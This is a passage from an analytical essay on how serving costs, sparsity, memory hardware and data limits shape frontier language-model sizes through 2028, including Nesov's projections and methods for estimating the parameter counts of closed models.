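The loss stays the same because one penalty replaces the other. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues use, the smaller size raises the parameter penalty from 0.123 to 0.150, and the extra text lowers the data penalty from 0.146 to 0.118. More traffic makes the best model smaller still:

| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute saved against the 30B model |
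|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30B | 1.56T | 52 | – |
| 5T | 16.4B | 3.27T | 199 | 16% |
| 10T | 13.6B | 4.4T | 326 | 28% |
| 100T | 7.8B | 16T | about 2,100 | 63% |

The last row extends their example with the same formula and constants. Increasing traffic tenfold, from 10 trillion tokens to 100 trillion, shrinks the best model by a factor of only 1.7. Below about 2.9B parameters, no amount of text can reach the required loss, because the parameter penalty alone exceeds the allowance for the parameter and data penalties combined.

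Their equations lead to a simple condition for the best size:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + S/3D)

Without traffic, the last bracket equals 1 and the condition is the ordinary compute-optimal one. Traffic raises the bracket, so the developer accepts a larger parameter penalty and chooses a smaller model. The bracket depends on the ratio of tokens served to training tokens. If both grow at the same rate, the bracket stays constant. Heavy traffic then makes models smaller at any given level of compute, but they keep growing with compute at almost the same rate as they would without users. Serving costs slow the growth of models only while traffic grows faster than training data.

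Developers have kept increasing the amount of training text relative to model size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1x a year since 2022. If training compute grows 5x a year, active parameters would grow by √5, or about 2.2x a year, at a constant ratio. If the ratio keeps rising 3.1x a year, they would grow by only √(5/3.1), or about 1.3x. Serving costs are not the only reason for the rise, because sparser models also have a higher optimal ratio.

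The calculation also assumes a fixed target for model quality, which affects the best size more than traffic does. For 10 trillion tokens served, Sardana and colleagues find a best size of 13.6B parameters to match the quality of a 30B model, as shown in the table, and 41.6B to match a 70B model. The best size triples for a reduction in loss of only 0.07. Lifetime cost favours the smallest model that can reach the target quality, but competition keeps raising that target.

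The case for small models is stronger when measured in dollars than in operations. Writing answers leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle because memory access is the bottleneck. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips use 50% of their capacity in training and in reading requests, but only 1% in writing answers. Under these assumptions, the cheapest way to match the 30B model's quality while serving about 5 trillion tokens is an 8.6B model trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. It costs $4.5 million over its lifetime, compared with $10.8 million for the 30B model. The 1% figure is at the low end of what they report for inference, and large batches use chips more efficiently, so the best size for a busy service should be between 8.6B and 16.4B.

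All these results depend on models continuing to improve as they are trained on more text. To check this, they trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so such a formula overestimates how well heavily overtrained models perform. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that scaling laws fitted only to compute-optimal runs predict the loss of overtrained models less accurately. The best sizes are therefore probably somewhat larger than those in the table, especially in the last row.

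### Many attempts by a small model

The lifetime cost calculated above assumes one answer per request. Because a small model costs less to run, it can make several attempts. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Those attempts cost about as much as a single attempt by a model with 16 times as many active parameters, so the larger model has to succeed more than 81% of the time to be the better choice.

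In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) account for repeated attempts when choosing model size. They set one compute budget for training and another for inference, so smaller models can make more attempts. At every compute level they tested, the best model was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and was trained on far more tokens per parameter.

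In one comparison with equal budgets, a 37-million-parameter model could make about 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter model could make about two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model was right at least once on 49.9% of the questions and the larger one on 27.3%. The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, though some of these wins mean little, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of easy science questions. Further training on three of the tasks weakened the preference for small models but did not remove it.

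Roberts and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so applying their result to frontier models is a very long extrapolation. Their measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. That suits code that can be checked with tests, but a customer who receives 27 different legal opinions still has to find the right one. Repetition also helps little when the model almost never succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, 27 attempts solve the problem only about 0.3% of the time. A larger model is therefore most likely to be worth its price on hard problems.

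Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, requires similar computation during training because the model has to generate those attempts itself, at about 2 × N operations per token. These tokens count like extra tokens served in the lifetime-cost formula, so heavy use of reinforcement learning also favours a smaller active size.

### Erdil's forecasts

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Better hardware would allow larger inference budgets, and he expected a larger model to gain more from a larger budget. A small one might lose coherence over long texts or fail to recognise the complex patterns in harder problems. He made two forecasts:

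- With a probability of about 80%, most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. He expected their release in the first half of 2025.
- After their release, there was about a 60% probability that frontier model sizes would grow by less than a factor of 10 over the following three years.

The first forecast is hard to score because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models. The second leaves room for fast growth, since he gave a 40% probability to at least a tenfold increase in three years. He expected the next generation to match or slightly exceed GPT-4 in size, so a tenfold increase would mean at least 18 trillion parameters by the first half of 2028. That is growth of 2.15x a year, slightly slower than the 2.3x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The adjusted historical trend gives 15 to 22 trillion parameters for the end of 2028, which would not be surprising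 under this forecast.

Erdil was more sceptical about models of 100 trillion parameters. He thought existing hardware could serve one at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. At that speed, an hour of continuous output would cost roughly $110 to $220, which is why he compared the expense to hiring a person for the task. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens, or 1/300 as much. Erdil guessed that most customers' budgets would be small enough for models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters to outcompete larger ones by using more tokens for reasoning, even if the larger models created a lot of economic value. He called this speculation and did not put much weight on it. Because his guess is only about most customers, a few companies could still use a very large model for their most valuable work.

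### How far a sparse model escapes

Lifetime cost restrains active parameters more directly than total parameters. In both terms of the formula, N stands for the weights that process each token. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, write the budget for a mixture-of-experts model accordingly:

6 × active parameters × D + 2 × active parameters × S = lifetime compute

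Total parameters matter in this calculation only because the weights and the KV cache must fit in memory. Inactive experts add almost no cost until the memory is full. From more than 280 training runs on models of up to 5B total parameters, Ludziejewski and colleagues estimate that, at a training budget of 10²² operations, going from one expert to 32 lowers the best active size from 18.8B to 12.2B parameters and raises the best number of training tokens by about half. At the same budget, the best number of experts rises with the hardware's memory, from 4 for a 24 GB chip to 16 for an 80 GB chip and at least 32 for a 640 GB server.

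Open-weight models have moved in the direction this predicts. Kimi K2 has less than half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B but about 15 times as many in total. Epoch AI's table gives it 484 training tokens per active parameter, which looks like extreme overtraining, but only 15.5 per total parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 per total parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20. The push towards small models has reduced these models' active parameter counts but has hardly affected their total counts.

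Sparsity only partly avoids the limit that serving costs place on model size, because serving involves more than arithmetic. Epoch AI's comparison of sparse and dense models found that a sparse model costs about as much to serve as a dense one with the same active parameter count when arithmetic is the bottleneck. This is the case when a service reads a user's text or generates answers slowly in large batches. Fast generation requires smaller batches, and most of the time is then spent reading weights from memory and moving data between chips. Under those conditions, a model that is 8x sparse costs about as much as a dense model half its total size. For the price of serving a given dense model, a developer could therefore serve a sparse model with eight times as many total parameters at low speed, but only about twice as many at high speed. Reasoning makes speed more valuable, so it discourages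 sparse models as well as large ones.

Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, found that sparsity offers even less relief from serving costs. On a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, the cost per token rose roughly in line with total parameters, because inactive experts took up memory that the KV cache needed and the server could handle fewer requests at once. Models with only four or eight experts were the cheapest to serve at a given quality, but they needed several times as much training compute. One compromise was to make a 16-expert model much smaller than the loss-optimal size and train it on more text. It matched the quality of a loss-optimal four-expert model at about half the serving cost. Overtraining therefore helps sparse models too, and in this case it reduces their total size.

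Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, identify the same loss of cache memory and a second penalty. Routing splits a batch among many experts, so the chips process fewer tokens each time they read an expert's weights. They conclude that an MoE model's training savings often vanish when it serves users, especially with long texts.

The memory problem is less serious on larger systems. Yun and colleagues used a server with 320 GB of memory, too little to hold DeepSeek-V3 even at 4 bits per weight. If a model's weights fill half of a system's memory, doubling the memory triples the room for the cache. Larger systems therefore weaken the strongest objection to adding inactive parameters, but they do much less to reduce the cost of active ones.

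## The view that models will grow to fill new hardware

Nvidia's newer racks hold more weights and read them faster. Nesov expects developers to use most of that capacity. His mid-2026 projection rises from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 30 trillion in 2027 and 240 trillion in 2028. The 2028 figure is about 86 times the size of Kimi K3.

For each year, he works out the largest model that the newest racks can serve at a reasonable speed and the largest that a developer can train well with its computing power and training text. The projected size has to stay within both limits.

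### The serving limit

The calculation starts from the time a chip needs to read all its HBM once. This memory comes in stacks, and the read time is a stack's capacity divided by its bandwidth. A stack on Nvidia's GB300 chips holds 36 GB and delivers about 1 TB a second, so reading it takes about 36 ms. A stack on the next generation, Rubin, also holds 36 GB but delivers 2.75 TB a second, which cuts the time to 13 ms. All the stacks in a rack are read in parallel, so reading the whole rack takes no longer than reading one stack.

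Nesov's target is 80 tokens a second for each request. He assumes that the model produces about three tokens each time it runs through its layers, using speculative decoding or multi-token prediction. A small component predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. At three tokens per pass, 80 tokens a second leaves 37.5 ms for each pass. A flat threefold gain is a simplification, because the benefit changes nonlinearly with the number of requests in a batch, as *The economics of speculative decoding* points out.

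Half of the HBM holds weights and the other half holds KV cache. If a model is too large for one rack, Nesov splits its layers across a pipeline of N racks, and every request travels from one rack to the next. With T as the time to read a rack's whole memory, a pass takes the sum of two times:

- Each rack reads all its weights, which fill half its memory. Over N racks, that takes N × T/2.
- Each rack works on only one Nth of the requests at a time, so it reads one Nth of its cache. That takes T/2N per rack, or T/2 over the whole pipeline.

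The total has to fit within the 37.5 ms:

(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 ms, or (N + 1) × T ≤ 75 ms

Because T is 24 ms, three racks of GB200, the chip before the GB300, would take 48 ms per pass, which is too slow. Two racks would take 36 ms, which is just fast enough.

The size limit follows directly. At 4 bits each, two weights fit in one byte, so half of a rack's memory holds as many parameters as the whole memory has bytes. A pipeline of N racks can therefore serve a model with N parameters for every byte of HBM in a single rack. For the three systems that matter most to the projection, the steps are:

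- GB300 in an Oberon rack: 75/36 is 2.1, so N can only be 1. One rack has a little over 20 TB of HBM, and the limit is about 20 trillion parameters.
- Rubin in an Oberon rack: 75/13 is 5.8, so N can be 4. Four racks of the same capacity give 83 trillion.
- Rubin Ultra in the larger Kyber rack: the read time is 12 to 13 ms, and Nesov again uses four racks. Each has about 110 TB, for a limit of 442 trillion.

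He assumes that enough racks are in place about a year after a system comes out, a schedule that delays to Kyber would upset.

| System | Year | HBM per system | Time to read it | Systems in the pipeline | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3T |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1T |
| GB200 Oberon | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27T |
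| GB300 Oberon | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20T |
| Rubin Oberon | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83T |
| Rubin Ultra Kyber | 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442T |

For 2029 and 2030, Nesov assumes groups of eight linked Kyber racks with Feynman chips, the generation after Rubin. The limits are then 1,700 and 2,900 trillion.

Speed matters as much as capacity in this method. GB300 and Rubin Oberon racks have the same amount of memory, so the fourfold rise in the limit from 2026 to 2027 comes entirely from faster reading. The rise from 2027 to 2028 comes mainly from capacity, because each Kyber rack holds more than five times as much while the read time hardly changes.

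The limit drops from 27 trillion parameters with GB200 to 20 trillion with GB300, even though the newer chip has 50% more memory at the same bandwidth, because the calculation assumes that weights and cache always fill the memory. An operator could leave a third of each GB300 rack's memory empty and get the GB200 result. Rounding down to whole racks also changes the results. If Rubin Ultra's memory reaches the top of the speed range that Nesov considers, T is 12 ms, a fifth rack fits within the 75 ms, and the limit rises to about 550 trillion.

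### What the serving limit leaves out

The formula counts only the time spent reading memory, which is a fair first approximation for interactive use. Nvidia's *Think Smart About Sparse Compute* reports that reading expert weights from HBM accounts for most of the delay when few tokens reach each expert. Nesov calls his limits overestimates because communication between chips and arithmetic also take time. He thinks a model designed for 80 tokens a second would generate perhaps 60 in practice. The limits would also halve if very large models turn out to need 8 bits per weight.

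The calculation accounts for the network only by requiring all of a layer's experts to sit within a single scale-up system. A pipeline sends each request from rack to rack only a few times per pass. Spreading each layer's experts over several racks would require two transfers between racks per layer, or 116 per pass for a model with DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers.

Published measurements support keeping this traffic on fast links. Nvidia got up to 1.8 times as much output per chip, at 100 tokens a second per user, when it spread experts over 32 chips instead of eight, and it credits the GB200 rack's fast links with making this practical. SemiAnalysis warns in *Wide expert parallelism* that the same traffic can become the bottleneck on the slower network between systems and cancel the benefit.

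DeepSeek spreads its experts over 40 servers, so the restriction isn't absolute. Nesov acknowledges this but doubts that it would work for models too large for a few of the new racks. He thinks the delays, or the design compromises needed to avoid them, would outweigh the benefit of the extra parameters. If he is wrong, the serving limit is higher than he estimates. That would make little difference in 2028, when he expects training to be the tighter limit.

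### The training limit

Nesov projects from compute using the usual inputs (the budget C, the tokens per active parameter r and the sparsity factor) and adds a limit on the amount of text.

He derives training compute from electrical power. He assumes that a 2026 model trains on about 300 MW of chips, for example 200,000 H100s. A 2027 model trains on 1 GW, or roughly 800,000 Nvidia Blackwell dies (each chip package contains two), and a 2028 model on 3 GW of Blackwell chips. These figures are roughly a quarter to a third of the computing power he expects a leading developer to have by the end of the preceding year. He also assumes that pretraining lasts three months and uses 40% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. An H100's peak at that precision is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 200,000 of them running at 40% of it complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. The same calculation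 gives 6 × 10²⁷ for 2027 and 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028.

To estimate the number of training tokens, he starts with Meta's report on Llama 3, which puts the best ratio for a dense model at about 40 tokens per parameter at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From experiments on sparse models, he estimates that the ratio is three times as high at 8x sparsity and six times as high at 30x, or about 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

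In Nesov's projection, developers run out of unique training data in 2027. He assumes that a developer has up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest from images, sound and video. When the formula requires more, he splits the shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model. If a run needs 4 times as many tokens as are available, for example, the developer trains a model with twice the usual active parameters and goes through the data twice. The compute stays the same because the model is twice as large but trains on half as many tokens as the formula requires.

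His results for the three years can be reproduced with √(C/6r):

- 2026, at 8x sparsity: √(1.3 × 10²⁷ / 720) is 1.3 trillion active parameters, trained on 160 trillion tokens. There is enough text. Eight times 1.3 trillion is about 10 trillion total.
- 2027, at 8x sparsity: the formula gives 2.9 trillion active parameters and 350 trillion tokens, 1.75 times the supply. The square root of 1.75 is 1.32, so the model grows to 3.8 trillion active and 30 trillion total, and sees the text 1.32 times.
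- 2028, at 30x sparsity: the formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. The model grows by a factor of 2.1, to 7.9 trillion active and about 240 trillion total, and sees the text 2.1 times.

If text were unlimited, the 2028 model would have only about 110 trillion total parameters, so more than half of its projected size is due to the lack of data.

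Once text is short, the two steps merge into one formula, with U for the number of unique tokens:

active parameters = (C/6)^(3/4) / (r^(1/4) × U^(1/2))

In this projection, active size grows with the three-quarter power of compute, whereas in compute-optimal training with enough text it grows with the square root. A tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the model 5.6 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues recommended almost exactly this rate, though for a different reason. More unique text would make the projected model smaller.

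The equal split is one of the less certain steps. Nesov says a paper from May 2026, apparently Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), can be taken to "vaguely suggest" it. In one of their tests, the usual 20 tokens per parameter would have required about 20 times as much text as they had. With strong weight decay, which keeps a model from memorising repeated text, their law gave a model about five times the usual size and four passes over the data, close to an equal split. With ordinary weight decay, it gave a model ten times the usual size and only two passes, and the result was worse. The test used almost a billion times less compute than Nesov assumes for 2028. By contrast, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that in small models the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes and repeating text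 covers nearly all the shortage.

### Which limit binds in each year

Nesov applied the same method to earlier years, starting with GPT-4:

| Year | Pretraining compute | Sparsity factor | Active parameters | Total parameters | Serving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8x | 170B | 1.3T | 1.3T |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 530B | 4.2T | 1.1–1.3T |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 900B | 7.2T | 27T |
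| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 1.3T | 10T | 20–27T |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 3.8T | 30T | 83T |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 7.9T | 240T | 442T |

The table shows the model sizes that compute and data would justify, but nobody could have served the 2024 size at the target speed. Nesov uses this to explain why models shrank that year. Developers had enough compute to train a model with 4 trillion parameters, but the eight-chip servers of the time could handle only a little over 1 trillion.

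Limited memory is a better explanation for why models shrank than for how much they shrank. Erdil's size estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are well below even the 2024 serving limit. If those estimates are roughly right, memory cannot have been the only reason, and the cost of serving so many users must also explain part of the drop.

The rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters of GPT-4 are somewhat above the limit for 2023. Nesov argues that developers could accept slower output then because models did not yet produce long chains of reasoning. For 2025, he thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was probably near the projected 7 trillion but came out before there were GB200 racks to serve it. A model of that size would need a pipeline of five eight-chip B200 servers. Reading the memory would take 68 ms per pass, which allows at most 44 tokens a second. He adds that if GPT-4.5 was faster than this, it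 may have been smaller. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so this example cannot test the method.

In 2026, training determines the number of active parameters, but the hardware still rules out high sparsity. At a sparsity of 30x, the same calculation would give a model of about 30 trillion parameters, too large for either two GB200 racks or one GB300 rack. At 8x, the 10-trillion-parameter model fits comfortably, and would fit on two GB200 racks even at 8 bits.

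Similarly, a 30x model in 2027 would have 3.2 trillion active and 96 trillion total parameters, 16% more than four Rubin Oberon racks can serve at the target speed. Nesov therefore stays at 8x and gets 30 trillion total parameters, almost two thirds below the limit.

By 2028 the serving limit is far above the size of any model he expects a developer to train. At 4 bits, the weights of the 240-trillion-parameter model take up about 120 TB, slightly more than one Kyber rack holds. Two racks would hold the weights and a cache of nearly the same size. A pass would take about 20 ms, so the model could write up to 150 tokens a second, nearly twice the target. He estimates that compute will remain the tighter limit after 2028, with models reaching 650 trillion parameters in 2029 and 1,400 trillion in 2031.

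### Where the jump in 2028 comes from

The projected size grows eightfold between 2027 and 2028, although compute grows only 3.3-fold. The higher compute budget alone makes the model 2.5 times larger. The rest comes from the move from 8x to 30x sparsity. This multiplies the total by 3.75, but it also raises the optimal number of tokens per parameter, which reduces the total by 16%, for a net factor of about 3.2. If Nesov had kept 8x sparsity in 2028, his formula would have given 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters.

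Using only two sparsity factors also makes the step look more sudden than it needs to be. Nesov has compute-optimal ratios for 8x and 30x, so he moves from one to the other, but a developer can choose anything in between. At roughly 25x, a model for 2027 would have a little over 80 trillion parameters and just fit on four Rubin Oberon racks. Growth from 2027 to 2028 would then be threefold, and most of the jump would come a year earlier. Nesov says it is unclear whether developers in 2027 would use the spare room for more sparsity or prefer shorter pipelines and faster answers.

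By the same arithmetic, the total parameter count could grow 24-fold from 2026 to 2028 on 15 times as much compute. If the share of active weights and the number of tokens per active parameter stayed the same, a model 24 times larger would need 24 times as many training tokens, and therefore 576 times the compute. Nesov's 2028 model needs far less because most of the added weights are inactive and because it is trained on far fewer tokens per active parameter than the 2026 model.

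### Why developers would use the room

Developers could choose not to build a 240-trillion-parameter model even if hardware can serve one. Nesov expects them to build it because total parameters add little to the cost of serving a model as long as they fit in memory. He separates the cost of reading a request from the cost of writing the answer. Reading takes arithmetic, so its cost rises with active parameters, and most tokens that a service handles are read rather than written. The cost of writing depends mainly on how much KV cache each request needs. The cache grows with the length of the text and the width of the model, and width grows at most with the square root of active parameters.

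Total parameters hardly affect either cost but improve the model, so a developer gains by adding inactive experts until the weights begin to slow the service down. Nesov concludes that the largest models will probably be at least about as big as he projects, and could be bigger if customers value them enough.

Extra parameters can still raise serving costs because they leave less memory for the cache. Yun and colleagues measured this loss on a small server, and *token economics* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to show how much it can matter on a full rack. A 10-trillion-parameter model fills about 5 TB of a GB300 rack at 4 bits and leaves 15 TB for the cache. Doubling its total parameters leaves only 10 TB. A pass takes 36 ms in both cases, because the rack reads its whole memory either way, but the larger model serves a third fewer requests per pass, so each output token costs 50% more.

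Serving costs constrain the active parameters more, and in the projection these grow sixfold between 2026 and 2028, to 7.9 trillion, which is 76 times the active size of Kimi K3. Nesov uses the ratio of tokens to parameters that gives the best model for the training compute, ignoring the cost of serving it. Developers who overtrain, as Sardana and colleagues recommend for heavily used models, would choose a smaller active size. But overtraining requires more text, and in Nesov's projection the text has already run out. Developers could still repeat the same data more often, with diminishing returns. How much serving costs reduce the 2028 size therefore depends partly on whether text is as scarce as he assumes.

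Nesov cites Chinese open-weight models as his example of developers filling the available memory. He thinks these models have been sized for eight-chip servers, which hold roughly 1 trillion parameters and came before the Oberon racks. Their developers have neither the compute to train a model with many active parameters nor the budget to serve one, so they fill the remaining memory with inactive experts, which makes the models very sparse. With more compute and the same total parameter count, he says, they would do better to make more of the parameters active.

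The disclosed sizes are compatible with this account. Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, fits the limits for H100 and H200 servers. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, exceeds those limits, but the same formula gives a limit of about 3.1 trillion for a pipeline of two eight-chip B200 servers. The match may be a coincidence. DeepSeek serves its models on dozens of servers at once, so the capacity of one or two servers doesn't strictly limit the size of its models.

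### Objections from commenters

The replies to Nesov's posts contain several objections, and they concern different inputs.

One commenter had long argued for higher sparsity than Nesov assumes. Nesov replied that high sparsity is most useful when data is plentiful. A sparser model needs more tokens for each active parameter, and a developer short of text can get them only by repeating what it has. The commenter then became more open to lower sparsity for the largest models, but pointed out that outsiders do not know how much data the leading developers have. Their data could include many images and videos, as well as code collected from users on subsidised plans.

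There is also disagreement about how far the benefits of sparsity extend. Nesov reads the experiments as showing that the gain keeps growing with sparsity as long as data is unlimited. A commenter called this trivial because, with infinite data, a model could become a giant table of questions and answers, which needs no computation at all. The same is true of any algorithm, so the limit can't be used to draw conclusions about real networks. The objection doesn't directly challenge the 30x figure, but it is a reason for caution about extrapolating beyond the range that experiments have covered. Nesov is also cautious about high sparsity, and in an earlier exchange he called 45x to 70x too much for his taste in the largest model anyone had yet attempted.

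The commenter who favoured sparsity also suggested replacing the Chinchilla scaling law with Farseer, a newer formula for how loss depends on model size and data. *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, which introduced Farseer, reports that it fits and extrapolates better than Chinchilla. The commenter reads the paper as also showing that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, while Nesov holds it constant at a given sparsity. Nesov answered that the Farseer experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, several million times below his figure for 2028, and that he has no strong reason to expect the ratio to change. The commenter replied that the errors of the Chinchilla fit are visibly non-random at both ends of the range.

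The argument is unresolved, but it has only a modest effect on the 2028 projection. When text is in short supply, the number of active parameters depends only on the fourth root of the ratio. If the true ratio were 480 tokens per parameter instead of 240, the projected model would shrink by 16%, to about 200 trillion parameters. The same commenter noted that code lowers the loss less per token than ordinary language does. This affects how many of the assumed 200 trillion tokens are useful, and in this formula a smaller effective supply makes the model larger.

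A more basic doubt is whether developers will fill the memory at all. In an earlier thread, a reader pointed out that some Chinese models were getting smaller. MiniMax's M2 was much smaller than its M1, and Alibaba's Qwen-Next, with 80 billion parameters, nearly matched a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The reader would not have been surprised if DeepSeek-V4 shrank too. The reply was that small experimental models are not evidence about whether large ones are feasible. All three developers have since turned to larger models, as Nesov would expect, though these are still far smaller than those in his projection.

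That reader also raised the possibility that reinforcement learning could take up 99% of future training compute, which might favour models much smaller than the pretraining formula gives. The reply was that reinforcement learning should have a best model size too, but researchers had not yet worked out what it is. Nesov's general caveat also covers this case: his figures hold only while the current way of building models remains relevant, and a new algorithm could change it at any time.

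## How large the leading closed models are now

Projecting a model's size by multiplying its present size carries any error in the starting figure through to 2028. At 2.3x a year, a closed model with 2 trillion parameters in October 2026 leads to 12.5 trillion at the end of 2028, and one with 6 trillion leads to 37.5 trillion. That threefold difference equals about 16 months of growth. Nesov works from hardware and training compute instead, but his method implies that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, so a good measurement of today's models would also test his projection.

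Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from the price and speed of its output, the obscure facts it can recall, or how well it reproduces famous texts. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has also stated model sizes in public.

### Price and speed

The oldest of these methods infers a model's size from its speed and price. Erdil used it to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200B parameters. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 output tokens a second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. A model that is both faster and cheaper is probably smaller, because chips running a smaller model have fewer weights to read for each token.

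To turn "smaller" into a number, he assumed that an hour on an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3. The $10 a customer pays for a million tokens covers 12,000 seconds of one chip's time, so each chip has to produce at least 83 tokens a second across all users for the service to break even. If OpenAI charges four times its costs, each chip has to produce 333. Larger batches raise the output per chip but slow each user's answer. Each model size therefore has its own curve of cost against speed, and smaller models cost less at any given speed.

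Epoch AI's internal cost model produced such curves for GPT-4 and for scaled-down versions of it. Erdil looked for a version that could comfortably exceed 100 tokens a second at OpenAI's price and still leave a profit, and settled on one about an eighth the size of GPT-4. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which he gives as around 200 billion. He says this could easily be off by a factor of 2.

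The assumed profit margin can introduce a larger error than that. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million. Erdil thought a very well optimised service might run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. Price and speed alone therefore allowed for a model of up to 1.8 trillion parameters. His guess of 400B depends largely on assuming that Anthropic charged well above its costs.

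The hardware is a bigger unknown now than it was in 2024. By Nesov's calculation, a model that runs at 80 tokens a second could have up to 1.1 trillion parameters on an H200 server, or up to 27 trillion on two GB200 racks, so estimating a model's size from its speed requires knowing which chips the developer uses. Speculative decoding adds to the uncertainty because it makes a model faster without making it smaller. The price narrows the range, but only for someone who also knows the batch size and what the newer chips cost to run.

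Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o is also scaled from GPT-4's size, so if the rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is wrong, the estimate is wrong by the same factor. The estimate presumably also relies on GPT-4o being as sparse as GPT-4, but a sparser model could have more total parameters at a similar cost.

### Factual recall

A model can't work out the year a small town was founded, so it has to store that fact in its weights. A larger model has room for more such facts. Li (2026) used this relationship in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate the sizes of closed models from their answers to 1,400 questions.

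Ordinary benchmarks don't work for estimating a model's size, because training methods keep improving. Among open-weight models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise by about 2 percentage points a month, so a newer model would look larger than it is. On Li's questions, the rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

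The questions come in seven tiers of 200. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth has one about when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh has one about which country the mountain Tadekho Hill is in. Li sorted the questions with six models of increasing size, from a 0.5B model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. An audit later removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers.

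A model's score is the average share of correct answers over the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Ten times as many parameters therefore add about 16 percentage points. To estimate a closed model, Li runs the formula backwards:

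parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an exponent of 3.67 and an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Each extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, so five points roughly double it.

| Model | Score | Estimated size | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7T | 1.5T–15.1T |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5T | 1.1T–11.2T |
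| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0T | 614B–6.3T |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 75.1% | 1.6T | 503B–5.1T |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1T | 334B–3.4T |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236B | 74B–753B |

Size explains 91% of the variation in scores among the open models (R² = 0.910), but the models span four orders of magnitude in size, and a line can fit such a range well while missing individual models by a factor of 3. Li tested the predictions by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its size from the rest. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 and 86% were within a factor of 3. The worst misses included Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, estimated at about 490B parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109B parameters but was estimated at 18B.

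The estimates for the largest models are the least certain. Li had calibration models at only two sizes of about 1 trillion parameters or more: Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 at about 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion. The 4.7 trillion estimate is therefore an extrapolation, and he warns that the error at that size is probably wider than the stated interval. The choice of calibration models matters less. Fitting the line to the MoE models alone raises the estimates to 5.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 4.0 trillion for Claude Fable 5.

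Comparing related models also indicates how large the error is. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, whereas models from different companies hardly ever do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro very probably share their weights, and their estimates agree at 2.0 and 2.1 trillion parameters. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro also appear to share a base model, but their estimates are 1.1 and 2.4 trillion. If they do share one, differences in later training or in reasoning can double an estimate without any change in size.

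### Why recall tracks total size

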